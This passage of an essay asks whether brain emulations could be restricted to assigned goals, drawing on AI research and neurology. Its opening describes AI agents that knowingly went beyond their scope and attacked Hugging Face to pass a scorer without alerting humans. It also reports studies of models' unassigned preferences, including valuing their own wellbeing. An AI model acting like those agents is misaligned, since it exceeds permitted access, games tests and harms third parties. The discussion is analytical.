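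The agents generally knew that they were exceeding their assignment. One wrote that the user had authorized only the target server. Another acknowledged that the attack was outside its intended scope, but decided to continue because the task was impossible and its peers were also attacking. One agent thought the attack was malicious, so it stayed out, and another stopped a plan to email a real researcher. Such refusals were rare. A search of all the records found between three and six cases where an agent considered alerting a human, but no agent tried to do so.

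Wijk and colleagues had only six days on OpenAI's premises to study over a thousand very long records, so they relied heavily on AI for the analysis and did not have time to check the classifications in the table carefully. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models whose agents took part, and could not rule out that it had misled them. The broad finding about motive is probably correct, since nearly every agent in the sample showed an interest in the scorer, but the smaller counts could easily be wrong.

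Even so, the incident is stronger evidence against premise (2) than the blackmail experiments, because nobody designed it to produce the result. The table in the off-switch example assumes that an owner can make her consent part of the em's goal, but telling a mind about a restriction has much less effect if the mind does not care about it. The instructions for ExploitGym forbade other methods, and the agents treated this rule mostly as an obstacle to a passing score.

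### From AI agents to ems

Any mind that plans, including an em, can work out that being switched off would keep it from reaching its goal. A manager could also give an em a task without realizing it was impossible, and the em might be under pressure to appear successful. Wijk and colleagues noticed that agents often understood one another's very terse messages immediately, possibly because they were copies of the same or similar models. Copies of one accountant might understand each other as easily.

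The rates for language models would not carry over to ems. Developers train language models on human writing and then reward them for completing tasks, and about 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack came from a research model that OpenAI described as highly persistent. An em would be as persistent as the person it was copied from, and most people who believed a test was broken would tell someone rather than commit a crime to pass it. A human hacker would also fear prison and worry about the people whose data he was stealing. But a faithful em would probably want to survive for its own sake, so a promise that a copy would finish its work might not console it.

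A modified em that wanted only what its owner assigned would be more like the planner in the table, in that it would not dread deletion. But if engineers removed everything the em wanted for itself, they would also remove its honesty and sympathy, and therefore the *s* that made it leave the switch alone. The owner would then have to assign those values along with the em's work.

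## Whether intelligence can work without forming goals

Premise (3) is that engineers can build ems that pursue only assigned goals and still do the work people want. This would be impossible if a mind had to form its own goals to be intelligent. Philosophers and AI researchers have argued about this mostly in relation to machines, but if every intelligent mind must form its own goals, ems must too.

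### What the orthogonality thesis leaves open

The orthogonality thesis seems to support premise (3), because it allows a highly intelligent mind to want almost anything, even just a tidy set of accounts. Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where each point is a possible agent. One of his examples is a mind that wants only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He allows a few exceptions. A very unintelligent system might lack the memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

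But every agent on the graph has a final goal, so the thesis does not cover a mind without one. The graph also shows each agent at a single moment, so someone could accept the thesis and still think that all intelligent minds drift from one point to another as they learn. Bostrom adds in a footnote that he claims only logical possibility. Giving a mind a particular goal might be very hard in practice, even for people who knew how to make it intelligent.

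He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and reasoning about means and ends. This settles part of the question in advance, because a mind that couldn't form subgoals would hardly count as intelligent.

Some philosophers think that clear reasoning also tends to shape final goals. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain as anyone does, unless it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony on Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Bostrom replies that such a man could still be excellent at working out how to get what he wants, so he might be irrational without being unintelligent. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, doubts this and borrows the philosopher Sharon Street's example of Hortense, who shares this indifference. Hortense books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save money on anaesthetic. She knows that when the day comes she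 will be horrified and cancel, so she has to arrange in advance to stop herself, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital.

Hortense's case suggests that a good planner would have trouble keeping goals that conflict so badly over time. But this rules out only some odd combinations of goals. An em that wanted the accounts closed every month, whatever the day of the week, would have no such conflict.

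### Subgoals and the choice of what to learn

Long tasks give a mind a practical reason to form subgoals. Suppose a job takes 20 steps and an em has three options at each step. There are 3<sup>20</sup>, or about 3.5 billion, possible sequences, too many to compare one by one. If the em picks five milestones, each four steps apart, and plans the stretches separately, it has to compare only 5 × 3<sup>4</sup> = 405. With *b* options at each of *n* steps, *k* evenly spaced milestones cut the work from

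*b*<sup>*n*</sup> to *k* × *b*<sup>*n*/*k*</sup>

The saving depends on choosing good milestones, and each milestone is a subgoal. A manager could choose them all for a short job, but a year-long job will run into problems she didn't foresee.

A mind also has to decide what to find out. Suppose an em accountant can record a lease in two ways and thinks that the first is 70% likely to be correct. Reading the contract would settle the matter, while reading the staff handbook would leave it no wiser. The value of reading something is the chance of getting the entry right afterwards minus the chance of getting it right now:

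contract: 1.0 − 0.7 = 0.3

handbook: 0.7 − 0.7 = 0

Goals guide thinking as well as action. An em working as an accountant sets itself the goal of reading a contract so that it can get an entry right. Petersen makes the same point about a mind that wants to produce paperclips. There are far more truths than it could ever learn, so it needs its goal to choose which ones to look for. It might study materials science, for example. The accountant's interest in the contract is instrumental, though, and would end once the entry was right.

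The argument becomes more troubling for an owner if one considers how much calculation an em would need to do. An em can't work out the value of every book in a library before opening one. Humans deal with this partly through curiosity, which makes some subjects interesting for their own sake. An em without curiosity might rely on habit or its owner's rules, but it would probably miss things that nobody had told it to look for. This is a good reason to expect final goals like curiosity to be useful, and it may be why people have them, but it doesn't show that intelligence is impossible without them.

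### Petersen on learning a goal

Petersen's main argument is about how a mind could get a complicated final goal. Engineers can't write out such a goal in full. Even "make as many paperclips as possible" leaves open whether staples count, whether a clip 20 nanometres long counts, and whether a clip counts if nobody has any paper left for it to hold together. A mind with this goal would have to learn the rest.

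Petersen uses the name "Hume's dilemma" for a puzzle about how anyone could learn a final goal. If a mind changes its goal for a reason, the reason must come from some other standard, and that standard seems to have been its real final goal all along. If it changes the goal for no reason, it hasn't learned anything.

Petersen's solution is specificationism, the view that people start with vague ends and make them more exact, checking each version against their other aims and their beliefs about the world. He thinks that this test of overall fit, or coherence, can guide the reasoning without being a further goal. His example is Scrooge, who comes to value warm company over money. Saying that Scrooge always wanted happiness and found a better way to get it explains little, because "happiness" is too vague an aim. Petersen sees no sharp line between finding the means to a vague end and working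 out what the end is.

The method he discusses resembles the weighted guess that the em bookkeeper used to interpret "close the accounts", except that the mind is guessing at its own final goal. Interpreting an assignment can therefore gradually turn into acquiring a final goal. An em told to "keep the books in good order" might spend years refining its idea of good order and end up with standards that its manager never had in mind and would not accept.

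Petersen then tries to derive ethics from coherence. Software is so easy to copy and alter that a software mind would see no sharp line between its future selves and its descendants, or between its past selves and its makers. It would therefore treat its designers' intentions as evidence about its own goal. The designers' goals are connected in the same way to other people's, and Petersen finds it plausible that looking for a coherent way to fit everyone's goals together is ethical reasoning.

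He gives about a 30% chance that superintelligent minds would automatically be ethical. He also makes an exception for simple goals. If engineers could specify a paperclip exactly, down to the alloy and the range of sizes, a mind might have nothing left to learn about its goal, and then "we would still be in serious trouble".

The step to ethics is the weakest, because a mind can know what its makers wanted without wanting it too. A burglar may know that the homeowner wants to keep her jewellery. Petersen himself cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who tries to cause as much suffering as possible. The claim that complicated goals need working out is much more convincing, and it does not depend on the 30%. An em would have less to work out than a machine built from scratch, since it would already know what people use paperclips for, but it would still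 have to apply that knowledge to cases nobody had considered.

### Tools and agents

Some researchers have proposed building intelligent systems that leave the goals to people. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, distinguished tools from agents. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which works out a good route and displays it but does not drive the car. An agent would do the same calculation and then act on the result. Karnofsky thought even very advanced AI could work as a tool, with a person reading its suggestions and deciding what to do.

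In his 2016 reply, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen argued that agents would beat tools in two ways. An agent can act at once, while a person has to read a tool's advice before acting on it, so competing firms would give up the tool. He also expected agents to be better at answering questions, because they can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and how long to think about each part of a problem. If he is right, a tool would need some of an agent's abilities to answer hard questions well.

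The market has mostly developed as Branwen argued it would. The chatbots that became popular after 2022 were close to Karnofsky's tools, and they sold well. But in 2025 AI companies began selling agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which edit files and run programs themselves. Developers also used reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length before answering, which supports Branwen's claim about thinking.

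Turning a chatbot into an agent takes little extra equipment. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) did this with 20 models by giving them a command line and web access and telling them they had some free time. But if agents sell better than tools, that may be because they are more convenient, and a tool could be just as intelligent.

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) offered another alternative to the all-purpose agent. He expected companies to develop large numbers of AI services, each with a bounded task, budget and deadline. One service might translate documents while others designed circuits or tested the designs. Building new services could also be divided up this way, so society could automate nearly everything without creating any mind that had long-term aims.

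Companies now sell many bounded services, such as fixing a bug or researching a question, but they usually run them on one general model rather than separate specialists. Bounded tasks also give less protection than Drexler's picture suggests. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 each had a separate task but still pooled their work. Hanson's "spurs", short-lived copies that do one job, would be the em version of a bounded service. Each spur would have a narrow assignment but the mind of a whole person, including any wish that person had to live past the end of the job.

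In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" with two parts, one that generates theories to explain data and one that uses the theories to answer questions. Both parts would estimate their own uncertainty, and neither would have goals in the world. Bengio's group suggests using the Scientist AI for research and as a guard on other AI. As a guard, it would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, and the system would block the action if that probability was too high.

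One objection is that users could turn the Scientist AI into an agent. They could ask which action would be most likely to make a company rich, take that action, report the result and ask again. The goal would then belong to the users and their program, although the intelligence came from a system that had no goals. Another objection, which follows from Branwen's argument, is that science involves choosing experiments, and a system that never chose any might learn more slowly than one that did. Bengio can reply that the Scientist AI could rank experiments by how much each would reduce its uncertainty and leave the choice to people. That seems workable for many problems, though slower. The idea has not yet been tested commercially, because the leading commercial systems of 2026 are mostly agents.

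None of these designs transfers easily to an em. An em limited to giving written advice would still be a person, with reasons to slant that advice. Bengio's group would train a predictor from scratch, whereas an em would predict using a brain that developed this skill while looking for food, friends and status. If the Scientist AI worked, it would show that some intelligence doesn't need goals in the world, and it would be a reason to build one instead of an em.

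### Preferences that nobody assigned

If engineers give a mind no preferences about some subject, it might have none. Language models provide a partial test. Developers train them to be helpful and harmless, but presumably don't tell them how to rank a kayak against a new species in the Amazon. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for such rankings in 23 models. They drew up 500 outcomes, from "You receive a kayak" to a 10% fall in global poverty, and asked each model which of two it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked about each selected pair 20 times, half of them in reverse order, so that a habit of picking the first option would cancel out.

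They then looked for a set of scores that would explain the answers. In their model, the score of an outcome *x* varies around an average *μ*<sub>*x*</sub> with variance *σ*<sub>*x*</sub><sup>2</sup>, and the chance of preferring *x* to *y* is

*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (*μ*<sub>*x*</sub> − *μ*<sub>*y*</sub>) / √(*σ*<sub>*x*</sub><sup>2</sup> + *σ*<sub>*y*</sub><sup>2</sup>) )

Φ, the standard normal distribution function, turns the gap between the averages into a probability. This probability is 50% if there is no gap and about 84% if the gap equals the square root. Random answers fit such a model badly because they often form cycles, with *x* preferred to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*.

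Mazeika and colleagues found that the scores correctly predicted 92.0% of GPT-4o's preferences on pairs they had not used for the fitting, compared with 50.3% for a program that answered at random. More capable models were more consistent, and their preferences were more alike. The researchers suspect the preferences are similar because the models learned from much the same data.

Larger models also treated some outcomes as means to others. In one test scenario, working hard raised the chance of promotion. Larger models gave starting points such as working hard scores that roughly matched the value of the outcomes likely to follow. This match largely disappeared when the researchers used unrealistic odds, for instance by making hard work reduce the chance of promotion.

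Some of the preferences were disturbing. According to Mazeika and colleagues, GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were more averse to futures in which their strongest preferences had been reversed, though the researchers say this does not show that current models actively resist changes to their values.

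The result about nationality depends on the answer options. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reports that when GPT-4o rated its preference between lives in 11 countries on a five-point scale, it chose the neutral midpoint every time. When the researchers removed the midpoint, a ranking of countries reappeared. A forced choice can make an arbitrary way of breaking ties look like a value. But GPT-4o may have chosen the midpoint because its training taught it to answer obvious questions about equality that way.

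Later researchers reproduced the consistency but questioned what it means. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted scores to the choices of seven newer models and predicted new choices with 94.4% accuracy on average. They then tested whether the models would work harder for outcomes they preferred. Each model wrote an essay, a grant abstract, an incident report or a translation for an imaginary competition. The researchers told the model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked high or low. A panel of other models judged the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake.

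The entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the decided comparisons, indistinguishable from chance. The models could do better. When the prompt simply urged them to try hard, their entries won 76.8% of the time against entries written without the urging. So a model can rank outcomes consistently without being motivated by that ranking, at least for this kind of effort. A mild preference, such as for tea over coffee, might not lead a person to write a better report, but one would expect some effect when human lives are at stake.

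Preferences seem to matter more when a model chooses its own work. Wang and colleagues had 20 models do, or at least begin, the tasks the models picked. When choosing between a short and a long version of the same job, the models usually favored the short one more for tedious jobs, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative ones, such as inventing metaphors. The difference was larger in more capable models. Nearly all the models liked questions similar to what they wrote about when left to themselves, and all 20 strongly avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome.

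Wang and colleagues call many of these preferences emergent, meaning that the aims of training don't easily explain them. For instance, developers often reward models for doing tedious tasks, and they had no obvious reason to teach models to dislike real-estate work, which ranked lowest among the types of job tested.

These experiments are good evidence that a capable mind can end up with preferences that nobody meant to give it, but much weaker evidence that it needs them to be capable. Models become more capable partly by learning from more human writing, and human writers complain about tedium, so models may have picked up a dislike of it from that writing. A model's preferences may also be easy to replace, though nobody knows how to do the same to a copied brain. When Mazeika and colleagues trained a small model on the answers of a simulated citizens' assembly, its agreement with the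 assembly rose from 73.2% to 90.6%.

### Which goals intelligence needs

Theory gives a very strong reason to think intelligence needs planning. A mind that never set subgoals could not work through a long task or decide what to look up, and on Bostrom's definition it wouldn't be intelligent. An owner can't stop an em from choosing subgoals, so to prevent harmful ones she has to influence which ones it chooses.

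Interpreting is almost as hard to avoid. A mind could do without it only if its assignment were already exact, like a program's task of calculating digits of pi. Nearly all paid work involves vaguer goals, so an em hired to do it would have to decide what those goals mean. Petersen is probably right that this sometimes changes the goal, which makes it hard to allow interpreting while forbidding every form of acquiring.

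The theoretical case that intelligence requires acquiring new final goals is weak, because a mind can work out the means to a fixed goal without wanting anything else for its own sake. Bostrom lists several situations in which planning could lead an agent to alter its final goals. For example, it might adopt a new final goal so that others will trust it to keep a promise, or save resources by deleting part of a goal that takes up a lot of memory and would hardly ever affect a decision. These changes depend on the agent's circumstances, though, and a mind that never made them could still plan well. Curiosity and other drives probably make thinking more efficient, and the experiments on language models suggest that unassigned preferences appear easily. Both points make a ban on self-derived goals harder to enforce, but not necessarily impossible. A human brain may also depend on its drives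 in ways that a designed mind would not, which is a question for clinical evidence.

Intelligence doesn't seem to require judging orders either, except in the minimal sense that anyone who obeys an order has accepted it. An em would need to notice when two instructions conflicted, but it could settle the conflict by asking which one its manager cared about more. To refuse an order as wrong, it would have to care about something besides the order. If Plato was right that reason can motivate people by itself, a mind that understood why the order was wrong might come to care just by understanding. Bostrom answers that a mind could be extremely good at planning and still lack the faculty needed for that kind of understanding.

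## What brain injuries and animal experiments show about motivation and intelligence

People who have lost their drives through brain damage offer the best available test of whether an em's intellect could work without drives. The closest known human cases to a mind without goals of its own are some patients with damage on both sides of the basal ganglia, a group of cell clusters deep in the brain that exchange signals with the frontal cortex. These patients start almost nothing on their own, yet they act and reason well when somebody prompts them. Neurologists call the condition auto-activation deficit, psychic akinesia or athymhormia.

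### Patients who wait for a prompt

In 1981 the French neurologist Dominique Laplane and his colleagues published the first of their cases in *Obsessional-type compulsive behavior caused by bilateral circumscribed pallidostriatal necrosis*. The patient was a previously healthy young man who had developed a brain disease after a wasp sting in 1968. It left him with strong compulsions and a "mental vacuum", but no anxiety or doubt. *Pure psychic akinesia with bilateral lesions of basal ganglia* (Laplane, Baulac and colleagues, 1984) described three patients who moved almost normally and had normal intellectual capacities, but were inert unless someone stimulated them. In 1989 Laplane, Levasseur and colleagues reported eight more cases in which patients had lost their drive but kept their intellect.

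*Auto-Activation Deficit* (Laplane and Dubois, 2001) describes a businessman who could play bridge at a high level once somebody got him started. Bridge players have to infer what cards the others hold and plan several tricks ahead, so he could evidently still form subgoals during a game. Left alone, patients with this deficit may sit with an unlit cigarette or stand behind a lawn mower without mowing. They typically say that their minds are empty when nobody is stimulating them.

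*Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease* (Habib, 2004) contains the fullest case description, of a university professor who had been energetic, started work as early as three in the morning, and loved gardening, reading and fine cooking. At 60, after several tiny strokes in the caudate nuclei (part of the basal ganglia), he lost interest in everything within a few weeks. He told his doctors, "I do things just because I ought to, without any liking or enthusiasm." He ate "by principle", without appetite. For more than seven years he never began a conversation with his neurologist. He sat in silence until the first question, then answered briefly and appropriately. When asked what he had been thinking about during the silence, he always said that he had been thinking of nothing.

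Others neglected even basic needs. A retired police officer with similar damage never asked for food, even after more than 24 hours without eating, and seemed as satisfied with dishes he used to dislike as with those he used to like. A 19-year-old woman stayed where she was under a beach umbrella as the shade moved away, and her parents found her badly sunburnt. Scientific American's *Drowning Mr. M*, apparently describing the same woman, adds that she had felt the heat. The article is named after a man with a brain tumour pressing on his basal ganglia, who stopped swimming in his own pool and sank. He knew that a few strong kicks would save him, but he made them only when he saw his daughter diving in to rescue him.

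These patients did not seem depressed, because they reported no sadness or dark thoughts. Some could still recognize that an event was sad. A retired teacher called her nephew's death "quite tragic" and said it would once have devastated her but was now not such a big deal.

We can be less sure that the patients' minds were empty. Someone who does nothing unprompted may not search her memory when a doctor asks what she was thinking, and "nothing" is the easiest answer. But the patients' behaviour fits what they said. The professor's words suggest that he still had some reason to act, since a sense of what he ought to do got him out of bed.

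### Test scores

The professor did well on most tests, with an intact memory, normal concentration and a high general intellectual level. The exception was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a person sorts cards by colour, shape or number and has to work out the correct rule from being told only "right" or "wrong". The professor had not found the first rule after 50 cards, and the police officer did moderately badly on the same test. Because patients have to keep coming up with their own guesses, this test may be closer than an ordinary memory test to what an employer wants from a skilled worker.

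*Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions* (Adam, Leff and colleagues, 2013) describes how a patient with apathy responded to rewards. KD, a 41-year-old man with a normal IQ, had suffered strokes that damaged the globus pallidus on both sides of his brain. The basal ganglia send much of their output through this structure. He lost his job and then didn't bother to claim unemployment benefit. He had loved music but never set up his music system after moving house.

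In one experiment, KD watched a traffic light and moved his eyes to a target when it turned green. The instructions were to earn as much money as possible. A movement *t* milliseconds after the green light earned

*R* = 150 × *e*<sup>−*t*/100</sup> pence

Someone who waits for the green light usually moves about 280 milliseconds after it appears and earns 9 pence. Someone who guesses when it will appear might move after 63 milliseconds and earn 80 pence, but moving before it appears costs 10 pence. Healthy men gambled on about 42% of trials, and half of their gambles succeeded. KD moved early on only 8%, and most of those moves were mistakes. He averaged 14 pence a trial, compared with 18 for the healthy men.

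KD understood and followed the instructions, but he did not discover the better strategy that the healthy men found. A worker who is indifferent to rewards might similarly do an assigned job correctly without finding ways to do it better. An hour after one dose of L-dopa, a drug that the body turns into the chemical messenger dopamine, KD began to gamble. His early movements rose from 14% in the first hundred trials to 43% in the last hundred. A drug that acts directly on dopamine receptors worked even better, and over several weeks he became more motivated and sociable.

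The difference between obeying an instruction and working for a reward also appeared in a test of grip strength. In *Disconnecting force from money*, Schmidt and colleagues (2008) asked patients with auto-activation deficit to squeeze a handle at different levels of force, and in a separate task let them win more money by squeezing harder. When instructed, the patients varied their grip as well as a comparison group with Parkinson's disease did. But they didn't squeeze harder for larger sums, although their skin's sweat response to the money was similar to the comparison group's, which suggests that they registered the money's value without acting on it.

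### Drive and intellect can recover separately

If drive and intellect depend on different circuits, one should sometimes recover without the other. *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation* (Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues, 2019) follows LD, a 26-year-old kitchen aide whose heart had stopped after a heroin overdose. He woke from a two-week coma with almost no initiative and described complete mental emptiness. L-dopa and other drugs did not improve his drive. The table compares his scores 15 months and three years after the overdose.

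| Test | Typical score | 15 months | 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning with patterns (Raven's matrices) | 100 | 99 | 92 |
| Verbal intelligence | 100 | 79 | 84 |
| Words recalled without cues | 39 | 15 | 13 |
| Words recalled with or without cues | 46 | 40 | 40 |
| Words produced for a given letter | 16 | 3 | 9 |
| Card-sorting rules found | 5 | 2 | 3 |

Over the same period, his scores for loss of drive and emotional indifference improved by about 75%. He began choosing films to watch, went shopping regularly and said he was dreaming again. But he still had trouble planning anything complicated and relied on other people to direct him.

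LD's reasoning with patterns was average while his drive was still severely impaired, which is good evidence that someone can reason well without much drive. Without help, he recalled only about a third as many words as a typical person, but with cues he recalled nearly as many, so he had probably stored most of the words and couldn't retrieve them unprompted. His unprompted recall did not improve as his drive returned, so lack of drive was probably not the whole cause. His low verbal score may be partly due to his having only eight years of schooling.

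Habib describes a travelling salesman who showed the opposite pattern of recovery. He had small strokes on both sides of the thalamus, which relays signals from the basal ganglia back to the cortex. At first he had trouble with memory and abstract reasoning, and a profound lack of drive. His thinking improved over the first 12 months, but his drive did not. He stayed in bed until somebody told him to get up, and once dressed he went back to bed or spent the day in an armchair.

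Together, the cases of LD and the salesman make it unlikely that loss of drive is just a mild form of general mental impairment. But both patients also had other impairments, and such cases are few. Habib thinks loss of motivation is common after brain damage but usually comes with other problems, especially with memory and attention. Neurologists are also more likely to publish a case with a sharp contrast between intellect and drive, so the published cases probably make the two look more separable than they usually are.

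### Loops through the basal ganglia

*The behavioural and motor consequences of focal lesions of the basal ganglia* (Bhatia and Marsden, 1994) reviewed 240 published cases of damage to the basal ganglia. It found abulia, a loss of initiative and spontaneous thought, in 28% of patients with damage to the caudate nucleus and 10% of those with damage to the lentiform nucleus, which includes the globus pallidus. Most patients with damage to either area did not have abulia, presumably because it depends on which fibres are lost and whether the damage is on both sides.

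The neurologists Richard Levy and Bruno Dubois proposed a more detailed account in *Apathy and the functional anatomy of the prefrontal cortex-basal ganglia circuits* (2006). They define apathy as a reduction in voluntary, goal-directed behaviour, and separate three causes:

- In emotional apathy, a person's feelings no longer guide what she does. It follows damage to the orbital and medial prefrontal cortex or the parts of the basal ganglia connected to them.
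- In cognitive apathy, she has trouble working out a plan. It follows damage to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex or its partners in the basal ganglia.
- In auto-activation deficit, she cannot start thoughts or actions herself, although she can respond to other people. It is the most severe form, and usually follows damage to the globus pallidus on both sides.

Levy and Dubois suggest that the basal ganglia normally amplify whichever signal matters most at the moment, so the frontal cortex can pick it out. Without this amplification, thoughts of lunch, an unpaid bill and a ringing phone might each be too weak to lead to action, though a direct question could still be strong enough.

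Habib compares the system to three connected gears. One loop of brain tissue deals with movement, another with thinking, and a third carries emotional value and turns the other two. If the emotional loop breaks, the other two still work, but only when another person sets them going. Habib rejects Laplane's view that the basal ganglia merely activate the frontal cortex in a general way. The salesman's case supports Habib, because a generally underactive cortex should have kept the salesman's reasoning impaired as well.

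On any of these accounts, the ability to reason lies at least partly outside the tissue that prompts people to reason. This supports premise (3) of the argument for restricted ems, that engineers could remove an em's own goals and keep its usefulness. But the same tissue seems to prompt people to work on an employer's goals as well as their own. Some patients also acquired compulsions, such as having to count until they reached a multiple of nine, so even a nearly empty mind could produce behaviour nobody asked for.

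### An accountant who could no longer choose

Damage to the frontal cortex can leave a person active and intelligent but ruin his decisions. Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described the best-known example, patient EVR, in 1985. He was a successful accountant, married with children. When he was 35, surgeons removed a large tumour from beneath his frontal lobes. The operation destroyed much of the orbital and lower medial frontal cortex on both sides.

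Afterwards EVR still scored in the superior range on intelligence tests, but he put his savings into a business with a man of doubtful reputation and went bankrupt. He lost several jobs because he was late and disorganized. His marriage ended, and so did a second one. Small decisions could take him hours. Before choosing a restaurant, he would compare the seating plans and menus of several and drive past to see how busy they were. His behaviour was unchanged eight years after the operation. Because he did so well on tests, some people thought he was faking.

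In 1991 Jeffrey Saver and Damasio gave EVR written social problems. He could think of several solutions, predict their consequences and reason about moral dilemmas at least as well as healthy people. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), Damasio describes a patient called Elliot, whose history closely matches EVR's. After listing many sensible options for one problem, Elliot said he still wouldn't know what to do.

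Damasio's explanation is that feelings normally narrow the options. A healthy accountant who feels uneasy about a dishonest partner rejects the deal before analysing it. Without such feelings, EVR had to compare every option by reasoning alone, which took too long and often went wrong. If this is right, engineers who removed an em's feelings to prevent it from forming its own goals could also impair its judgement in pursuing the goals they gave it. An em bookkeeper, for example, might spend so long comparing spreadsheet layouts that it missed a deadline.

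Other researchers have questioned the evidence for this explanation. Much of it came from a card game in which some decks win in the long run and others lose. Damasio's group reported that healthy players developed a sweat response to the bad decks before they could say which ones were bad, while patients like EVR never developed it. Tiago Maia and James McClelland (2004) found that healthy players who choose well can usually say which decks are better if the experimenter questions them carefully. So conscious knowledge may explain much of what Damasio attributed to gut feeling.

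That weakens Damasio's theory about how feelings help, but EVR's failures still need an explanation. A narrower one is that the destroyed tissue compared the values of options, and that feelings were only one of the inputs. In either case, a mind can know how to solve a problem and still be bad at deciding what to do about it. Unlike the professor, EVR did not wait for prompts. He started ventures and changed jobs. In terms of the four-part division of self-derived goals, he could still plan, interpret, acquire new aims and judge what others asked of him, but he could no longer rank all of these sensibly.

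### Errands and neglected instructions

Some patients with frontal damage do well on intelligence tests and badly in daily life. Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess (1991) suspected that this was because an examiner sets each test problem, says when to begin and stays in the room. They sent three patients with head injuries, who had scored well on intelligence tests, to do errands in a London shopping street. The patients had to buy a few cheap items, be at a certain place 15 minutes after starting, and find out four facts, such as the previous day's exchange rate for the French franc. The rules included spending as little as possible and not entering a shop unless they were going to buy something.

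None of the errands was hard by itself, but the patients left some undone and broke the rules much more often than healthy people did. Shallice and Burgess concluded that the patients had trouble remembering what they intended to do after a delay when nothing reminded them. In this respect the errands are a better model of an em's job than an intelligence test. An em might be told on Monday to close the accounts, chase two late invoices and warn the manager if cash ran low. If cash ran low on Thursday, it would have to remember to give the warning without anyone mentioning it.

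John Duncan and his colleagues found a similar failure in healthy people in 1996, using a much simpler task. Pairs of letters and digits flashed side by side, and participants read aloud the letters on one side. Near the end of each trial, a plus sign meant they should watch the right side from then on, and a minus sign meant the left. Some people ignored the sign trial after trial, although they could repeat the rule when asked. Duncan calls this goal neglect. It was common in patients with frontal damage, but among healthy people it occurred almost only in those who scored well below average on fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

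One explanation is that the same brain systems keep a goal in mind and solve new problems. To solve a hard puzzle, someone has to pursue several small goals in order, such as finding a pattern in the rows before checking the columns, so a person who loses track of goals will do badly. If Duncan is right, engineers can't weaken an em's general capacity to hold goals without making it less intelligent.

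But the experimenter set the goal that participants neglected in Duncan's experiment, and Shallice and Burgess set most of the errands. These studies are strong evidence that intelligent work requires keeping an assigned goal active and breaking it into steps, but hardly any evidence that it requires a mind that wants something of its own. An em that failed at goals in this way would be safe only in that it rarely finished anything, and it would be as likely to neglect a safety rule as a bookkeeping task.

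LD's case complicates any simple link between goals and fluid intelligence. At three years, his score for reasoning with patterns was near average, but he still needed help to plan complicated activities. So a single reasoning test, even one that usually predicts much about people, can miss damage that would leave someone unable to do their job.

### Mice without dopamine

Experimenters can remove a single chemical from an animal's brain, which is much more selective than the damage a stroke does to a person. In 1995 Qun-Yong Zhou and Richard Palmiter reported breeding mice whose brains could not make dopamine. They disabled a gene needed to make both dopamine and a related messenger, noradrenaline, then restored it only in the cells that make noradrenaline. The pups seemed normal at first. After about two weeks they became very inactive and nearly stopped eating and drinking, and they died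 within a few weeks of birth unless they received L-dopa. A daily injection made them move about and eat for several hours before they became inactive again.

The mice could chew and swallow, and they could still tell what tasted good. Claire Cannon and Palmiter found in 2003 that mice without dopamine drank little but still preferred sweetened water to plain water. They would not do what was needed to get enough of it. When researchers used a virus to restore dopamine production in the caudate and putamen, the same region where some of the human patients had damage, the mice ate enough to survive without injections.

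Siobhan Robinson, Palmiter and colleagues (2005) tested whether the mice could learn without dopamine. The mice had to find food in one arm of a T-shaped maze. They would normally have been too inactive to do this, so the team gave them caffeine, which got them moving without replacing the dopamine. When the mice later received L-dopa, their choices showed that they had already learned where the food was. The team concluded that mice need dopamine to seek rewards, but not to like them or learn about them.

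This result gives some support to premise (3), because it suggests that an animal can learn about rewards without the usual drive to pursue them. But it does not extend to every kind of learning. In 2009 Jonathan Fadok and colleagues reported that mice without dopamine failed to learn that a signal predicted an electric shock, and that L-dopa restored this ability. An em without dopamine signals might therefore have trouble learning which mistakes to avoid, even if it could learn where files are kept.

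Starvation kills the mice, but an em would not starve because it has no body to feed. An owner could store an em without drives for years and start it when she had a question. But the mice were learning to choose between two arms of a maze, which is much simpler than learning new tax law. Caffeine also worked only because it made the mice active in some other way, so they still needed a substitute for their missing drive.

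### Hawkins and Byrnes

Jeff Hawkins and Steven Byrnes agree on much of this picture of the brain but draw different conclusions from it. In *A Thousand Brains* (2021), Hawkins argues that the neocortex, which makes up about 70% of the human brain, learns a model of the world. He compares the model to a map, which can show the way from one town to another but has no goals of its own. Hunger, fear and lust come from older parts of the brain. An engineer could build something like the neocortex without adding those, and Hawkins sees no reason for such a machine to become ambitious. He accepts that it would need some motivation to act, but says that goals would not appear by themselves, so its designers could choose them.

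In 1994 Jaak Panksepp and colleagues reported that rats whose neocortex was removed soon after birth still played together. So some drives can survive without the neocortex, much as LD stayed good at pattern puzzles despite a severe loss of drive.

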